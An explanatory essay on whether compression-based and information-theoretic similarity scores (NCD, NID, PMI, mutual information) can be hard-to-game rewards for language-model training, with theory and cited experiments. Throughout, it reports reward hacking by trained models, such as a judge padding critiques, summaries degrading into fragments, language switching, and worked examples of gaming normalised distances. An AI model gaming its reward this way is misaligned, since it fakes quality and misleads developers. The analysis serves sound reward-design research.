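# Can compression-based similarity measures serve as hard-to-game reward signals?

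## What is a compression-based reward, and what would make it hard to game?

A compression-based similarity measure uses a file compressor to compare two texts. If adding one text to the other takes few extra bytes after compression, the two share a lot of material and the measure counts them as similar. In *Clustering by Compression*, Cilibrasi and Vitanyi used the same method to sort genomes, languages, pieces of music and works of literature into families, without using any knowledge of biology or music.

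A compression-based reward uses such a measure to score the texts that a language model writes during training, and the training process adjusts the model so that its texts score higher. This is a much harsher test of the measure than sorting, because a model in training, unlike a genome, changes in whatever way raises its score. The question is whether compression-based measures and related information-theoretic scores are harder to game under these conditions than older scores that count shared words.

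### Why training needs a score, and how scores fail

In reinforcement learning, a standard method for this stage of training, the model being trained, called the policy, writes several answers to a prompt. A scoring function gives each answer a number, called the reward, and an update makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The scoring function can check the result of a sum or a piece of code, but there is usually no such check for a summary, a translation or advice, so developers use a proxy for quality instead.

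Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, define the "proxy gap" as the difference between the quality that developers want and the reward that they can compute. Reward hacking, also known as specification gaming, means raising the computed reward without achieving what it was meant to measure. The survey connects it with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. (The survey also speaks of "compression", but there the word means the reduction of many human goals to one score. It has nothing to do with file compressors.)

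In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a judge, a model that reads two answers to the same prompt, writes a critique and picks the better answer. A judge can pick correctly half the time by guessing, so the researchers wanted to reward the critique as well. They scored it by its similarity to a person's critique of the same two answers, using another language model to extract and compare the points in each. One measure of similarity was recall, the share of the person's points that also appeared in the judge's critique. On 49 labelled critiques, recall gave the right verdict on 46, the best result of the methods they compared.

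Once trained on this reward, the judge wrote far too many points, because each extra point was another chance to match one of the person's and recall does not penalize points that match nothing. The reward rose, but the judge's benchmark results fell.

### Scores that count shared words

The stand-ins that need the least compute compare a candidate (the text to be scored) with a reference (a text that developers already trust). Surface metrics do this by counting shared words or word sequences, and the two best known are BLEU and ROUGE.

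*BLEU*, published by Papineni, Roukos and colleagues in 2002, proposed scoring a machine translation by the share of its word sequences, from one to four words long, that also occur in a human translation. A "brevity penalty" lowers the score of translations that are too short. The basic form of ROUGE, a family of scores for summaries, instead measures the share of the reference summary's word sequences that also occur in the candidate summary. Another form, ROUGE-L, measures the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order.

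Both scores depend on matching words, so anything that produces matches raises them, even if the text makes no sense. Papineni and colleagues illustrate this with a candidate that consists of the word "the" seven times. If the reference is "The cat is on the mat", simple counting gives a perfect 7/7 because every word in the candidate occurs in the reference. BLEU therefore credits a word at most as many times as it occurs in any single reference, which cuts the result to 2/7. The candidate "of the" would still get full marks if a long reference contained that phrase, so BLEU also has a brevity penalty. Papineni and colleagues rejected simple recall because it rewards combining words from several references. Given the references "I always do", "I invariably do" and "I perpetually do", the candidate "I always invariably perpetually do" recovers the most reference words but is a worse sentence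 than any of them.

These repairs stop the particular tricks that prompted them, but not two general strategies: copying long phrases that the reference probably contains and packing in likely keywords. Both are easy in summarisation because the article in the prompt supplies the phrases and keywords.

In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) trained a news summariser with ROUGE-L as its reward. Its average score on ROUGE-1, which measures single-word overlap, was 41.16, compared with 38.30 under ordinary supervised training, but its average readability rating from human raters was 4.18 instead of 6.76 on a scale of 1 to 10. One of its summaries, of a report on a motor race, scored 50.00, against 41.58 for the supervised model's version, although it ended in fragments such as "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races."

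Surface metrics do not always collapse under training. In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested BLEU on pairs of chatbot answers that users had already compared. With five model-written references per prompt, BLEU matched the user's choice 74.2% of the time, compared with 76.7% for an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences and 65.1% for a rule that always picks the longer answer. The researchers then used BLEU as the reward to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Its average score over four benchmarks rose from 34.3 to 44.6, nearly as high as with the reward model (45.9). They attribute this result to stronger starting models, better references and better training algorithms. Their main runs made a single pass over 5,000 prompts, so it is unclear how BLEU would fare under longer training. Even so, BLEU is a respectable baseline that a compression-based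 reward has to beat.

### From compressed size to a reward

A lossless compressor shortens a file so that a matching program can restore every byte. The common tool gzip does this mainly by replacing repeated strings with short pointers to earlier occurrences and giving frequent symbols short codes. C(x) is the size in bytes of the text x after compression with a given compressor. For a page that repeats one sentence a hundred times, C(x) is not much larger than for the sentence alone, while a page of random letters shrinks far less.

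C(x) depends on the compressor. Its theoretical ideal is the Kolmogorov complexity K(x), the length of the shortest program that outputs x. For example, a few lines of code can print the first million digits of π, so their Kolmogorov complexity is tiny, but gzip looks for repeated strings and gains almost nothing beyond the fact that every character is a digit. The conditional version, K(x|y), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x given y as input. No algorithm can compute K(x) for every text, so in practice a real compressor has to take its place.

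The normalized compression distance, or NCD, is the measure that Cilibrasi and Vitanyi built from compressed sizes, as a practical substitute for an ideal distance defined with Kolmogorov complexity. Write xy for the file that contains x followed by y. Then

NCD(x,y) = (C(xy) − min{C(x), C(y)}) / max{C(x), C(y)}

Suppose a candidate x compresses to 1,000 bytes, a reference y to 900 bytes, and the two together to 1,200 bytes. The NCD is (1,200 − 900) / 1,000 = 0.30. The candidate takes up 1,000 bytes when compressed by itself but adds only 300 bytes, or 30% of that, once the compressor has processed the reference.

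The division matters because the same absolute difference can be large or small relative to the objects compared. Cilibrasi and Vitanyi point out that two genomes of 18,000 bases that differ in 9,000 places are very different, while two genomes of three billion bases with as many differences are almost the same.

A distance is low for similar texts and a reward should be high for them, so the natural reward is 1 − NCD(x,y), with y as the reference. In the example it is 0.70. A little algebra turns it into

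1 − NCD(x,y) = (C(x) + C(y) − C(xy)) / max{C(x), C(y)}

which is the number of bytes saved by storing the texts together, divided by the size of the larger one. The table below works out some simple cases for a reference of 900 bytes. The sizes are illustrative and assume a compressor that recognises every repetition at no cost.

| Candidate | C(x) | C(xy) | NCD | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The worked example | 1,000 | 1,200 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
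| An exact copy of the reference | 900 | 900 | 0 | 1 |
| Unrelated text of the same size | 900 | 1,800 | 1 | 0 |
| The reference plus as much unrelated text | 1,800 | 1,800 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A tenth of the reference | 90 | 900 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

Padding halves the reward here, whereas a pure recall score would still give full marks to a text that contains the whole reference. A short excerpt also scores badly, even without a separate brevity penalty. But an exact copy earns the highest reward. That does little harm if the policy never has access to the reference. If the reference is in the prompt, as when a developer scores a summary against its source article, copying it is the policy's best strategy.

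Real compressors can give distances above 1, which would make the reward slightly negative. Cilibrasi and Vitanyi found that this sometimes happened with gzip and bzip2, another common compressor. The distances in their experiments often lay between 0.85 and 1.2. That range would give rewards from −0.20 to 0.15, so a training run might have to work with small differences near the bottom of the scale.

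### Language models as compressors

With gzip, the reward depends on shared strings, so it is more like BLEU than its mathematical origin suggests. For example, "The doctor was late" and "The physician did not arrive on time" mean nearly the same thing, but gzip saves almost no space by compressing them together. To exploit the similarity, a compressor would need to model which words tend to occur together, as a language model does.

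A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Arithmetic coding uses these probabilities to compress text, storing each token in about −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gave it. A token with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and a token with probability 1/1,024 takes ten. To restore the text, the decoder runs the same model and uses the stored bits to select the right token at each step. The size of the compressed file does not include the model.

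Adding up the tokens gives the code length of the whole text, L(x) = −log₂ p(x). It plays the part of C(x), with bits in place of bytes. The other pieces of the NCD carry over too. The probability of x followed by y is p(x) · p(y|x), and taking logarithms gives

L(xy) − L(x) = −log₂ p(y|x)

The left side is the extra cost of y after x. The right side is the code length of y when the model has x in its context, or L(y|x) for short. Subtracting this from the cost of y alone gives the pointwise mutual information, or PMI:

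PMI(x,y) = log₂ p(y|x) − log₂ p(y) = L(y) − L(y|x)

PMI is therefore the number of bits that one text saves in encoding another. If a reference takes 240 bits to encode by itself and 180 bits with the candidate in the context, the PMI is 60 bits.

Cilibrasi and Vitanyi use the same subtraction for ordinary compressors. They define the information in x about y as C(y) − C(y|x), where C(y|x) = C(xy) − C(x), and show that 1 − NCD equals this information divided by C(y) whenever y has the larger compressed size. In the example with 240 and 180 bits, the reward would be 60/240, or 0.25, if the candidate had a smaller code length than the reference. So a PMI score and an NCD reward differ in the choice of compressor and in the final division.

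Raw PMI tends to grow with the length of the text, since a longer text has more bits to save. It can also be negative, when the candidate leads the model to expect something other than the reference. The order of the texts matters in practice too. Under true probabilities, x saves as many bits on y as y saves on x, but a language model's estimates of the two may differ, so a developer has to decide which text the model should predict.

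Averaging PMI over many pairs of texts from the same source gives mutual information (MI), which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Many information-theoretic scores that researchers now propose for language models are estimates of PMI or MI. Unlike gzip, these scores can give credit for a paraphrase. But they make the reward depend on a particular language model's probabilities, and a policy might exploit any oddity in them.

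### Three tests of a reward

"Hard to game" is a matter of degree. In *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) considers an unhackable reward model likely impossible, citing earlier theoretical work. "Hard to game" can also refer to three different properties, and each needs its own test.

Researchers can test whether a score agrees with human judgement on ordinary text. They collect texts that nobody produced with the score in mind, ask people to rate them, and check how often the score ranks them the same way. Papineni and colleagues tested BLEU like this on two human translators and three machine systems, and BLEU ranked the five in the same order as the human judges did.

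Another is resistance to fixed manipulations. A researcher chooses an edit that should not improve a text, such as adding filler or repeating a sentence, applies it to many texts, and checks whether the score goes up. Scoring the candidate made of seven copies of "the" is a small version of this test.

The most demanding test of whether a reward is hard to game is adaptive optimisation, in which a search or training run looks for anything that raises the score. The search can be as simple as generating a hundred answers and keeping the highest-scoring one. People then check whether quality has risen too, either by judging the results themselves or by using a measure that played no part in the search.

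A measure that does well on one of these tests may do badly on the next. Recall ranked first in Wang and colleagues' agreement test but failed as soon as they trained their judge on it. BLEU's repairs handle the trick texts in the original paper, but Gehrmann says early attempts to train models on word-overlap scores produced high-scoring text that was not fluent. Gehrmann also says that reward models' benchmark results, which mostly measure agreement with human preferences, correlate poorly with the quality of the models trained with them.

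This is because the tests use different texts. An agreement test samples texts that exist before training, but training then produces new kinds of text for which nobody has compared the score with human opinion. A test with prepared edits covers more, but only the edits that the researcher thought of. *MO-GRPO* (2025), a paper on training with several rewards at once, describes a case that few people would have thought to test. Translation models that were supposed to write Chinese often wrote in some other language, because this raised one of the two metrics in their reward. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), a model that learned to write stories from its own verification scores started to insert stray non-English tokens into the stories.

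A known weakness in a reward does not always make training fail. The policy is rewarded only for texts it produces. If a fluent model almost never writes a string of disconnected keywords, training has nothing to reinforce, and the flaw in the score may go unused. This may be part of why BLEU worked for Chang and colleagues with modern models after it had caused so much trouble with older ones.

A similarity reward that looks sound early in training can fail if training continues. After the failure with recall, Wang and colleagues switched to F1, a score that also penalises points the person did not make. In their main comparison, judges trained with the added similarity reward did better from about 70 training steps onwards than judges rewarded only for picking the better answer. The researchers extended training in other runs, which also used a learned model to predict the similarity reward.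 There, the judge began to repeat identical critiques and its answers became excessively long. The similarity reward rose while the reward for picking the better answer fell.

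## Why might information-theoretic scores resist gaming?

Two theorems give reason to think that information-theoretic scores might resist gaming. The first, universality, says that if two texts are similar under at least one reasonable measure, they are also similar under an ideal distance based on Kolmogorov complexity. The second, the data-processing inequality, says that editing a text cannot increase its mutual information with a second text that the editor has not seen. However, both theorems concern idealised quantities, and a policy in training does not quite meet the inequality's condition on the editor.

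### The information distance and the NID

The information distance E(x,y) is the length of the shortest program that turns x into y and also turns y into x. Vitányi, Balbach and colleagues (2008), in *Normalized Information Distance*, give the example of a photograph and its negative. A pixel-by-pixel comparison puts the two as far apart as possible, but the instruction "invert every pixel" turns either into the other, so their information distance is tiny. A blank canvas and the *Mona Lisa* are far apart, because a program that produces the painting has to contain a description of it. Going back to the blank canvas is easy, but the harder direction sets the length. Up to a small logarithmic term,

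E(x,y) = max{K(x|y), K(y|x)}

*Information Distance* (2010) proves that the information needed to convert one string into another can always overlap as far as possible with the information needed to convert it back. Converting in both directions therefore takes almost no more information than converting in the harder direction alone. For example, if two unrelated random binary strings have equal length, a record of the positions where they differ is enough to convert either into the other.

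Universality compares E with a large class of "admissible" distances. A distance D belongs to the class if it meets two conditions. A computer must be able to approximate D(x,y) from above, getting closer as it runs for longer. And only a limited number of texts may lie close to any given text x: the sum of 2^(−D(x,y)) over all other texts y must not exceed 1. This density condition excludes degenerate measures, such as one that puts every pair of different texts at distance 1/2. For every admissible D,

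E(x,y) ≤ D(x,y) + a constant

where the constant depends on D but not on the texts.

The information distance is an absolute number of bits, so it needs a correction for size, as the NCD does. The normalized information distance, or NID, is the corrected version:

NID(x,y) = max{K(x|y), K(y|x)} / max{K(x), K(y)}

The normalized information distance (NID) is the ideal that the normalized compression distance (NCD) approximates, and it ranges from 0 to 1, apart from negligible errors. The number of bits that two individual texts x and y have in common is I(x:y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x,y), where K is Kolmogorov complexity. As *The similarity metric* points out, 1 − NID is I(x:y) divided by the complexity of the more complex text, which has the same form as 1 − NCD.

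The NID is also universal, in that it is at most f(x,y) + O(1/K) for every normalised distance f that meets similar conditions, where K is the smaller of the two complexities. The proof is a counting argument. Suppose f puts y at distance 0.1 from x, and y is the more complex of the two. The density condition for normalised distances allows fewer than 2^(0.1·K(x)+1) texts within that distance of x. A program that has x as input can list those texts, so it needs only y's position in the list to print y. That position takes about 0.1·K(x) bits to write down, so K(y|x) is at most about 0.1·K(x), up to a constant. Dividing by K(y), which is at least K(x), gives an NID of about 0.1 or less.

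### Universality makes similarity hard to hide, not hard to fake

BLEU measures only word sequences, so a policy can raise its score by getting them right and neglecting everything else. A measure that responds to every computable regularity seems to prevent this, because there is no single feature for the policy to concentrate on.

Compression-based similarity seems to resist some kinds of gaming in plagiarism detection. Students who copy a program often disguise it by renaming variables, reordering statements or inserting useless ones. Vitányi and colleagues describe SID, a system that compares programs using a compression-based measure related to the NID. Field experiments suggest that SID performs competitively and is more robust than other detectors against some of these disguises, such as inserting irrelevant code. When a disguise removes one kind of similarity, the compressor can still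 use the others.

A plagiarist tries to make similar texts look different, whereas training on a similarity reward pushes a policy to make its text look similar to a reference, whether or not the text is any good. Here the inequality helps the policy. If the NID is at most f(x,y) for any admissible measure f, then the reward 1 − NID is at least 1 − f(x,y), so a candidate that does well on any one admissible measure does at least about as well on the NID. Cilibrasi and Vitanyi, in *Similarity of Objects and the Meaning of Words*, describe the NID as similarity according to the dominant shared feature, which can differ from pair to pair. To prevent gaming, a developer would need a guarantee that texts which differ in some important respect are far apart, and universality does not provide one.

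The density condition keeps trivial matches from earning much. If a candidate shares only its length with a reference whose Kolmogorov complexity is 8,000 bits (1,000 bytes), the match saves perhaps 13 bits, worth less than 0.2% of the maximum reward. But a feature that takes many bits to describe may still be easy for a policy to reproduce. Suppose every reference opens with the same disclaimer, which accounts for 400 of its 1,000 compressed bytes. A candidate made up of the disclaimer and 600 compressed bytes of unrelated text would have an NCD of (1,600 − 1,000) / 1,000 = 0.60 and earn a reward of 0.40 just for copying the disclaimer.

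The feature that dominates a compression-based similarity score may not be the content. Vitányi and colleagues report an experiment that used gzip to compute the NCD between translations of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights into 16 languages. The files all have the same meaning, but the NCD sorted them mostly into the main language groups. It also put English with the Romance languages, because so much English vocabulary comes from French and Latin. An ideal compressor would have found the shared meaning as well, but it would still have counted the shared vocabulary. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* acknowledges that the basic notions of entropy, Kolmogorov complexity and mutual information do not separate meaningful from meaningless information.

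### The data-processing inequality

Mutual information is defined for random variables, so the setting changes from two fixed texts to a whole population of tasks. Let X be the candidate for a randomly drawn task and Y the reference for the same task. Someone then edits X to produce X′, with or without the help of chance but with no further access to Y. The data-processing inequality states that

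I(X′;Y) ≤ I(X;Y)

For example, suppose each task is to describe one of four equally likely products, and the candidate and reference both make clear which one it is. They then share 2 bits about the product's identity, and no edit to the candidate can raise that amount. If an edit makes the candidate so vague that it only narrows the choice to two products, 1 bit remains. If an edit replaces each product's name with its own code word, both bits remain because the code word still identifies the product.

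This makes mutual information resistant to some kinds of gaming that work on surface metrics. Adding the same filler to every candidate leaves the true mutual information unchanged, and a policy that gives the same generic answer to every prompt scores zero. The disclaimer from the earlier example doesn't raise the score either, because it appears in every reference and so doesn't help distinguish one from another.

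Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling*, used the inequality to design payments for people whose answers nobody can check, such as students who grade each other's work. Their Mutual Information Paradigm pays each participant the mutual information between their report and that of a randomly chosen peer. Anything a participant does to their honest opinion before reporting it, such as shading, randomising or ignoring it, is a form of data processing, so it can only lower their expected payment or leave it unchanged. No strategy has a higher expected payment than honesty, regardless of how the others behave, and one participant's dishonesty can only reduce everyone else's payment. The same approach discourages laziness because a report made without effort is independent of the peers' opinions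 and therefore earns nothing.

Kong and Schoenebeck prove this for a family of measures called f-mutual information, which includes ordinary mutual information. Another member, based on total variation distance, measures how far the joint probabilities of X and Y are from what they would be if the two were independent. Unlike ordinary mutual information, it has a fixed upper limit. Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, built a score for language models on this version, called TVD-MI. They estimate it by asking a model whether two texts come from the same source.

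The guarantee does not penalise consistent relabelling. If a participant reports "good" for every bad item and "bad" for every good one, the mutual information stays the same. Kong and Schoenebeck show that no truthful mechanism that works without prior knowledge of the participants' beliefs can pay strictly more for honest reports than for relabelled ones. Similarly, a policy that reversed every verdict in its reviews would keep all its true mutual information with the references. A language model used as the scorer may well give such reviews lower scores, because its scores depend on the usual meaning of "good", but that protection comes from the scorer rather than the inequality.

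Kong and Schoenebeck also warn that their paradigm involves some "wishful thinking", since computing the payments requires the full joint distribution of everyone's opinions. Their practical mechanisms instead estimate the payments, for example from many similar questions. Anyone who scores text also has to estimate the payments rather than compute them exactly.

### When the score is only an estimate

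Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*, work out how much of the guarantee survives estimation. Let S be the score that a developer can compute, and consider a class of edits that includes leaving the text alone. Suppose that for every edit in the class, the average score of the edited texts is within ε of their true mutual information with the references. Write X′ for the edited candidates, as before. Then

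average S(X′,Y) ≤ I(X′;Y) + ε ≤ I(X;Y) + ε ≤ average S(X,Y) + 2ε

The first and last steps follow from the assumption about the estimator, and the middle step from the data-processing inequality. Therefore, no edit in the class can raise the average score by more than 2ε.

Suppose the true mutual information is 40 bits and ε is 5. The original candidates may score as little as 35 on average and the manipulated ones as much as 45, a gain of 10 bits without any new information. But an edit that destroys more than 10 bits of true information must lower the average score. The possible gain hardly matters if good and mediocre answers differ by 100 bits, but if they differ by only 4, the bound allows a manipulated mediocre answer to outscore a good one.

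The weight of the argument falls on ε, which has to cover every text that the edits can produce. Xu and colleagues call this a strong condition and expect that ε may be large when an edit produces texts unlike those the estimator handles well. They therefore test their scores with prepared manipulations, and they recommend adding adaptive tests in which an adversary searches for edits that raise the score. (Estimating mutual information also has limits of its own, even on ordinary text.)

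Optimisation makes the condition harder to meet because it selects for errors in the policy's favour. Suppose a hundred candidates have the same true value, and their scores have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5 bits. The highest score will be about 12.5 bits too high on average, so an estimator that is unbiased on ordinary candidates is biased on those a best-of-100 search keeps. Random errors differ from one task to the next, so a policy cannot learn much from them. But if the estimator consistently overrates some unusual style, every update that makes the style more common increases the average error.

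### Averages, single texts and new texts

Even with a perfect estimator, the inequality only compares averages over many tasks, so an edit that lowers the average can still raise the score of a particular text. Suppose candidate and reference each end in a verdict, accept or reject, with both verdicts equally common, and that they agree 80% of the time. When they agree, the verdict adds log₂(0.8/0.5), or 0.68 bits, to the PMI. When they disagree, it subtracts 1.32 bits. The verdict therefore adds 0.28 bits on average, so a policy that drops its verdicts lowers its average score, although it raises the score of one text in five.

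An editor who cannot see the reference does not know which text that is, so they cannot use the trick. But someone who generates several candidates and keeps the highest-scoring one does use the reference, because the score depends on it, and the condition behind the inequality then fails. The condition can also fail if the policy is trained repeatedly on the same prompts and memorises what their references contain. This is a reason to measure progress on prompts not used in training.

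A more serious limitation is that the inequality compares a candidate only with edits of that candidate. Training can change the policy so that it writes entirely different texts from the same prompts, and these may share more information with the references than the old ones. Training is meant to increase shared information, but this does not necessarily improve the text. Robertson and Koyejo therefore limit their formal claim to strategies that process what the writer already had. They note that the link between resistance to gaming and quality can break when adaptive strategies "add shared but unhelpful overlap".

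A policy with fixed weights writes its candidate from the prompt and some randomness, without seeing the reference. By the data processing inequality, the candidate cannot have more mutual information with the reference than the prompt has. A policy can reach this maximum by copying out the prompt. In a summarisation task, for example, no summary can beat the full article on true mutual information.

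This difficulty hardly arises in the settings that Kong and Schoenebeck consider, where a participant's information might be a judgement that a piece of work is good or bad, and the designer wants all of it. A summary, however, is supposed to leave most of the information out. Subtracting everything that the prompt already reveals about the reference does not help, because candidate and reference are independent in this setting once the prompt is known. The true mutual information that remains is therefore zero for good and bad policies alike. A developer has to limit length or judge concision in some other way.

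### Levin's law for individual texts

The data-processing inequality has a counterpart for individual objects that needs no averages. Levin (1984), in *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories*, proved that computation on x cannot increase I(x:y), the information x and y share, by more than a constant that does not depend on the objects. In Levin's words, "Torturing an uninformed witness cannot give information about the crime". *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) restates the result under the name "No information ex nihilo".

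*Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* gives a version that shows where the constant comes from. If a program q turns x into z, then, up to a fixed constant,

I(z:y) ≤ I(x:y) + K(q)

An edit can add at most as much information about the reference as the editing program contains. "Delete every other sentence" is a short program, so it can add very little. A program that replaces the candidate with the reference can add a lot, but only because it contains the reference.

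A random edit is also unlikely to add much information about the reference y. The probability that it adds d bits is at most a constant times 2^(−d), so a gain of 20 bits has odds of roughly one in a million. Deliberate selection has a similar limit. Specifying one of a hundred drafts takes about 6.6 bits, so the chosen draft can share only about 6.6 bits more with the reference than the hundred drafts did together. The gain over a typical draft can be larger, because the hundred together may already hold far more information about the reference than a typical draft does. But if the drafts are trivial variations on one text, and a search through them raises the score by hundreds of bits, nearly all of the rise must be error in the score.

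Levin's law is weaker against a trained policy, because the program q includes the model's weights, which can take up many gigabytes and may hold a lot of information about references seen in training. That makes the bound K(q) far too large to exclude anything. The law also concerns true Kolmogorov complexity, which no compressor computes.

### Distances lack this protection

The data-processing inequality and Levin's law limit how much information two texts share. The NID and the NCD divide the shared information by the size of the larger text, so an edit can change the score by changing the divisor.

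Suppose a reference compresses to 1,000 bytes. A candidate contains the whole reference plus new material that is true and useful. The candidate compresses to 1,500 bytes, and the two texts together compress to 1,510, so the NCD is (1,510 − 1,000) / 1,500 = 0.34. Deleting the new material makes the candidate identical to the reference. Each then compresses to 1,000 bytes and the two together to 1,010, so the NCD falls to 10 / 1,000 = 0.01. If the reward is 1 − NCD, removing the useful material raises it from 0.66 to 0.99.

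Compressing the texts together saves C(x) + C(y) − C(xy) = 990 bytes both before and after the deletion, so the deletion created no shared information. Only the divisor changed, from 1,500 to 1,000. A perfect compressor would not help, because the NID has the same form. Under such a reward, a policy with more knowledge than the reference contains scores best by leaving the extra knowledge out.

Vitányi and colleagues ran into the same effect in a question-answering system, with distances based on counts of web pages instead of compressed sizes. Asked which city Lake Washington is by, the ordinary normalised distance favoured Bellevue (0.47) over the better-known Seattle (0.57). Both answers are correct, but Seattle has many associations unrelated to the lake, and these counted against it. The system therefore used a "min distance", which replaces both maxima in the NID with minima:

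min{K(x|y), K(y|x)} / min{K(x), K(y)}

This version ignores extra material in the larger object, and it ranked Seattle (0.43) ahead of Bellevue (0.45). *Approximating Human-Like Few-shot Learning with GPT-based Compression* (2023) uses it alongside the ordinary version when compressing with a language model, on the grounds that question answering often depends on partial matches.

Using the min distance as a reward fixes the deletion problem but creates another. The table compares three possible rewards for a 1,000-byte reference. The sizes are again illustrative, with 10 bytes of overhead whenever the compressor encodes repeated material.

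| Candidate | Bytes saved | 1 − NCD | 1 − min distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reference plus 500 bytes of useful material | 990 | 0.66 | 0.99 |
| The reference plus 500 bytes of nonsense | 990 | 0.66 | 0.99 |
| The reference alone | 990 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| An excerpt of 100 bytes | 90 | 0.09 | 0.90 |

With the min distance, a policy no longer gains by deleting useful material, but an excerpt one tenth the length of the reference still gets close to the maximum score. The number of bytes saved, which corresponds to an unnormalised PMI score, is low for the excerpt and does not rise when useful material is deleted. It also does not fall when nonsense is added, so a policy could add as many guesses as it liked in the hope that some match.

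## What does the lack of an ideal compressor cost, and would an ideal one be enough?

Universality and Levin's law are theorems about Kolmogorov complexity, which no program can compute, so a real compressor has to replace it. In general, nobody can tell how far the compressor's results are from the ideal ones. For some pairs of texts, every computable substitute for the NID does about as badly as a constant guess. Those pairs are artificial, and for ordinary text the choice of compressor matters more: a language model can encode a research summary in a fifth of the space that gzip needs. But even an ideal compressor would not make similarity a safe reward, because a change that takes few bits to describe can reverse the meaning of a text.

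### Why no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity

The proof assumes that such a program exists and derives a contradiction. Suppose that a program called Measure takes any text x and returns K(x), the length of the shortest program that prints x. A second program, Search, uses it like this:

1. Go through all possible texts, from the shortest upwards.
2. Run Measure on each one.
3. Print the first text whose complexity is over a million bits, and stop.

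Search must find such a text, because there are infinitely many texts but only finitely many programs of up to a million bits. Search consists of Measure, which might take up 50,000 bits, plus a few lines of code for the loop and the number one million, which takes 20 bits. Suppose the total is 55,000 bits. Then a program of 55,000 bits prints a text that no program of up to a million bits can print. This is impossible, so Measure cannot exist. A longer version of Measure would lead to the same contradiction, because Search can use a larger number, and even a trillion takes only 40 bits to write down.

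The same search also rules out a program that returns only a guaranteed minimum for K(x), if that minimum can get arbitrarily large across texts. *The normalized algorithmic information distance can not be approximated* (Bauwens and Blinnikov, 2020) proves this by substituting the guaranteed minimum for K(x). So each method can certify complexity only up to some fixed limit.

An upper bound on K(x) is easy to get. If gzip shrinks a text x to 5,000 bits, then those bits plus the decompressor form a program that prints x, so K(x) is at most 5,000 bits plus the length of the decompressor. In principle, one can improve the bound by running all programs side by side and keeping the shortest one that has printed x so far. The bound eventually reaches K(x), but nobody can tell when, because a shorter program that is still running might yet print x. *Algorithmic information theory* (2008) calls this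 procedure "excessively slow" and notes that there is in general no way to tell whether the current bound is already a good one.

### The NID cannot be approached from either side

Better compression can lower the estimates of both the numerator and the denominator of the NID, so the estimated distance can move either way. Suppose two texts compress to 1,000 bytes each, and appending either one to the other adds 600 bytes to the compressed size, which gives a distance of 0.60. A better compressor finds more overlap, so the added size drops to 400 bytes and the distance falls to 0.40. An even better compressor shrinks each text on its own to 500 bytes but still adds 400 bytes for the second text, so the distance rises to 0.80.

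Terwijn, Torenvliet and Vitányi (2010) prove in *Normalized Information Distance is Not Semicomputable* that no algorithm can produce a sequence of estimates that only falls, or only rises, and converges to the NID for every pair of texts.

The estimates cannot approach the NID from above, as comparing a text x with itself shows. The instruction "leave it as it is" takes a few bits, so the NID of x and x is roughly 1/K(x). Ever lower upper bounds on 1/K(x) would give ever higher lower bounds on K(x), which the search argument has already ruled out.

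Bauwens and Blinnikov give a short proof for the other direction. For any large enough length n, some pairs of n-bit texts have an NID above 1/2, since two random texts have almost nothing in common. If an algorithm could approach the NID from below, a short program could run it on all pairs of length n until it confirmed one with an NID above 1/2. But given either text of that pair, a short program could get n from the text's length, rerun the search and output the other text. For large n, the pair's NID would therefore be close to 0, which contradicts its being above 1/2.

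The original proof by Terwijn and colleagues shows what kind of similarity a real compressor misses. It starts with a random string v and a string u that comes from a short program with an extremely long running time. Flipping each bit of v wherever u has a 1 gives a third string w. The short program for u is enough to turn v into w and back, so the two are almost identical by the information distance, but they look unrelated when running time is limited.

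*Nonapproximablity of the Normalized Information Distance* (2009), an earlier version of Terwijn and colleagues' paper, showed that no algorithm can approximate the NID from below to within about 1/2. For approximation from above, it ruled out only errors smaller than (log n)/n for texts of n bits. For a million bits that is 0.00002, which would hardly matter in practice. Bauwens and Blinnikov later proved that for any margin ε below 1/2, no function that an algorithm can compute, or even approach only from above or only from below, stays within ε of the NID on all pairs.

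This applies to the NCD with any compressor. With ε = 0.49, for example, the NCD and the NID differ by more than 0.49 for some pair of texts. A measure that always returns 1/2 is never off by more than 1/2, because the NID lies between 0 and 1 (for a suitable choice of programming language). In the worst case, then, even the best compressor approximates the NID practically no better than a constant 1/2 does.

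An algorithm can converge to the NID if its estimates may both rise and fall. But Bauwens and Blinnikov also show that for some pairs of texts of up to n bits, the number of times the estimates must change direction grows at least as fast as n/log n. An estimate that has not changed for a long time may still be far from its final value.

### What the worst case implies for ordinary text

The theorem guarantees that bad pairs exist for every measure, but not that they are common. The pairs in the proofs depend on patterns that take enormous computation to find, and people do not write such texts. Terwijn and colleagues suggest that natural data contain only the kinds of regularity that a good compressor detects, in which case the compressor's output would not be much longer than K(x). They add that one can speculate about this but not prove it. *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part II*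 (2010) calls replacing Kolmogorov complexity with gzip "quite a daring step".

According to *Multiclass classification utilising an estimated algorithmic probability prior* (2022), the quality of the approximation depends on the source of the data. Standard compressors should do reasonably well if the source is a simple machine with a fixed, finite memory, and badly if the source has a lot of computing power or produces many pseudo-random patterns. *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?* (2020) describes an attempt to turn this idea into a guarantee. If the data come from a restricted class of sources, a computable function can approximate K(x), and the probability of an error above k bits falls exponentially with k. But the work has not identified concrete classes for which this holds, so a developer who wants to score English prose cannot use the result yet.

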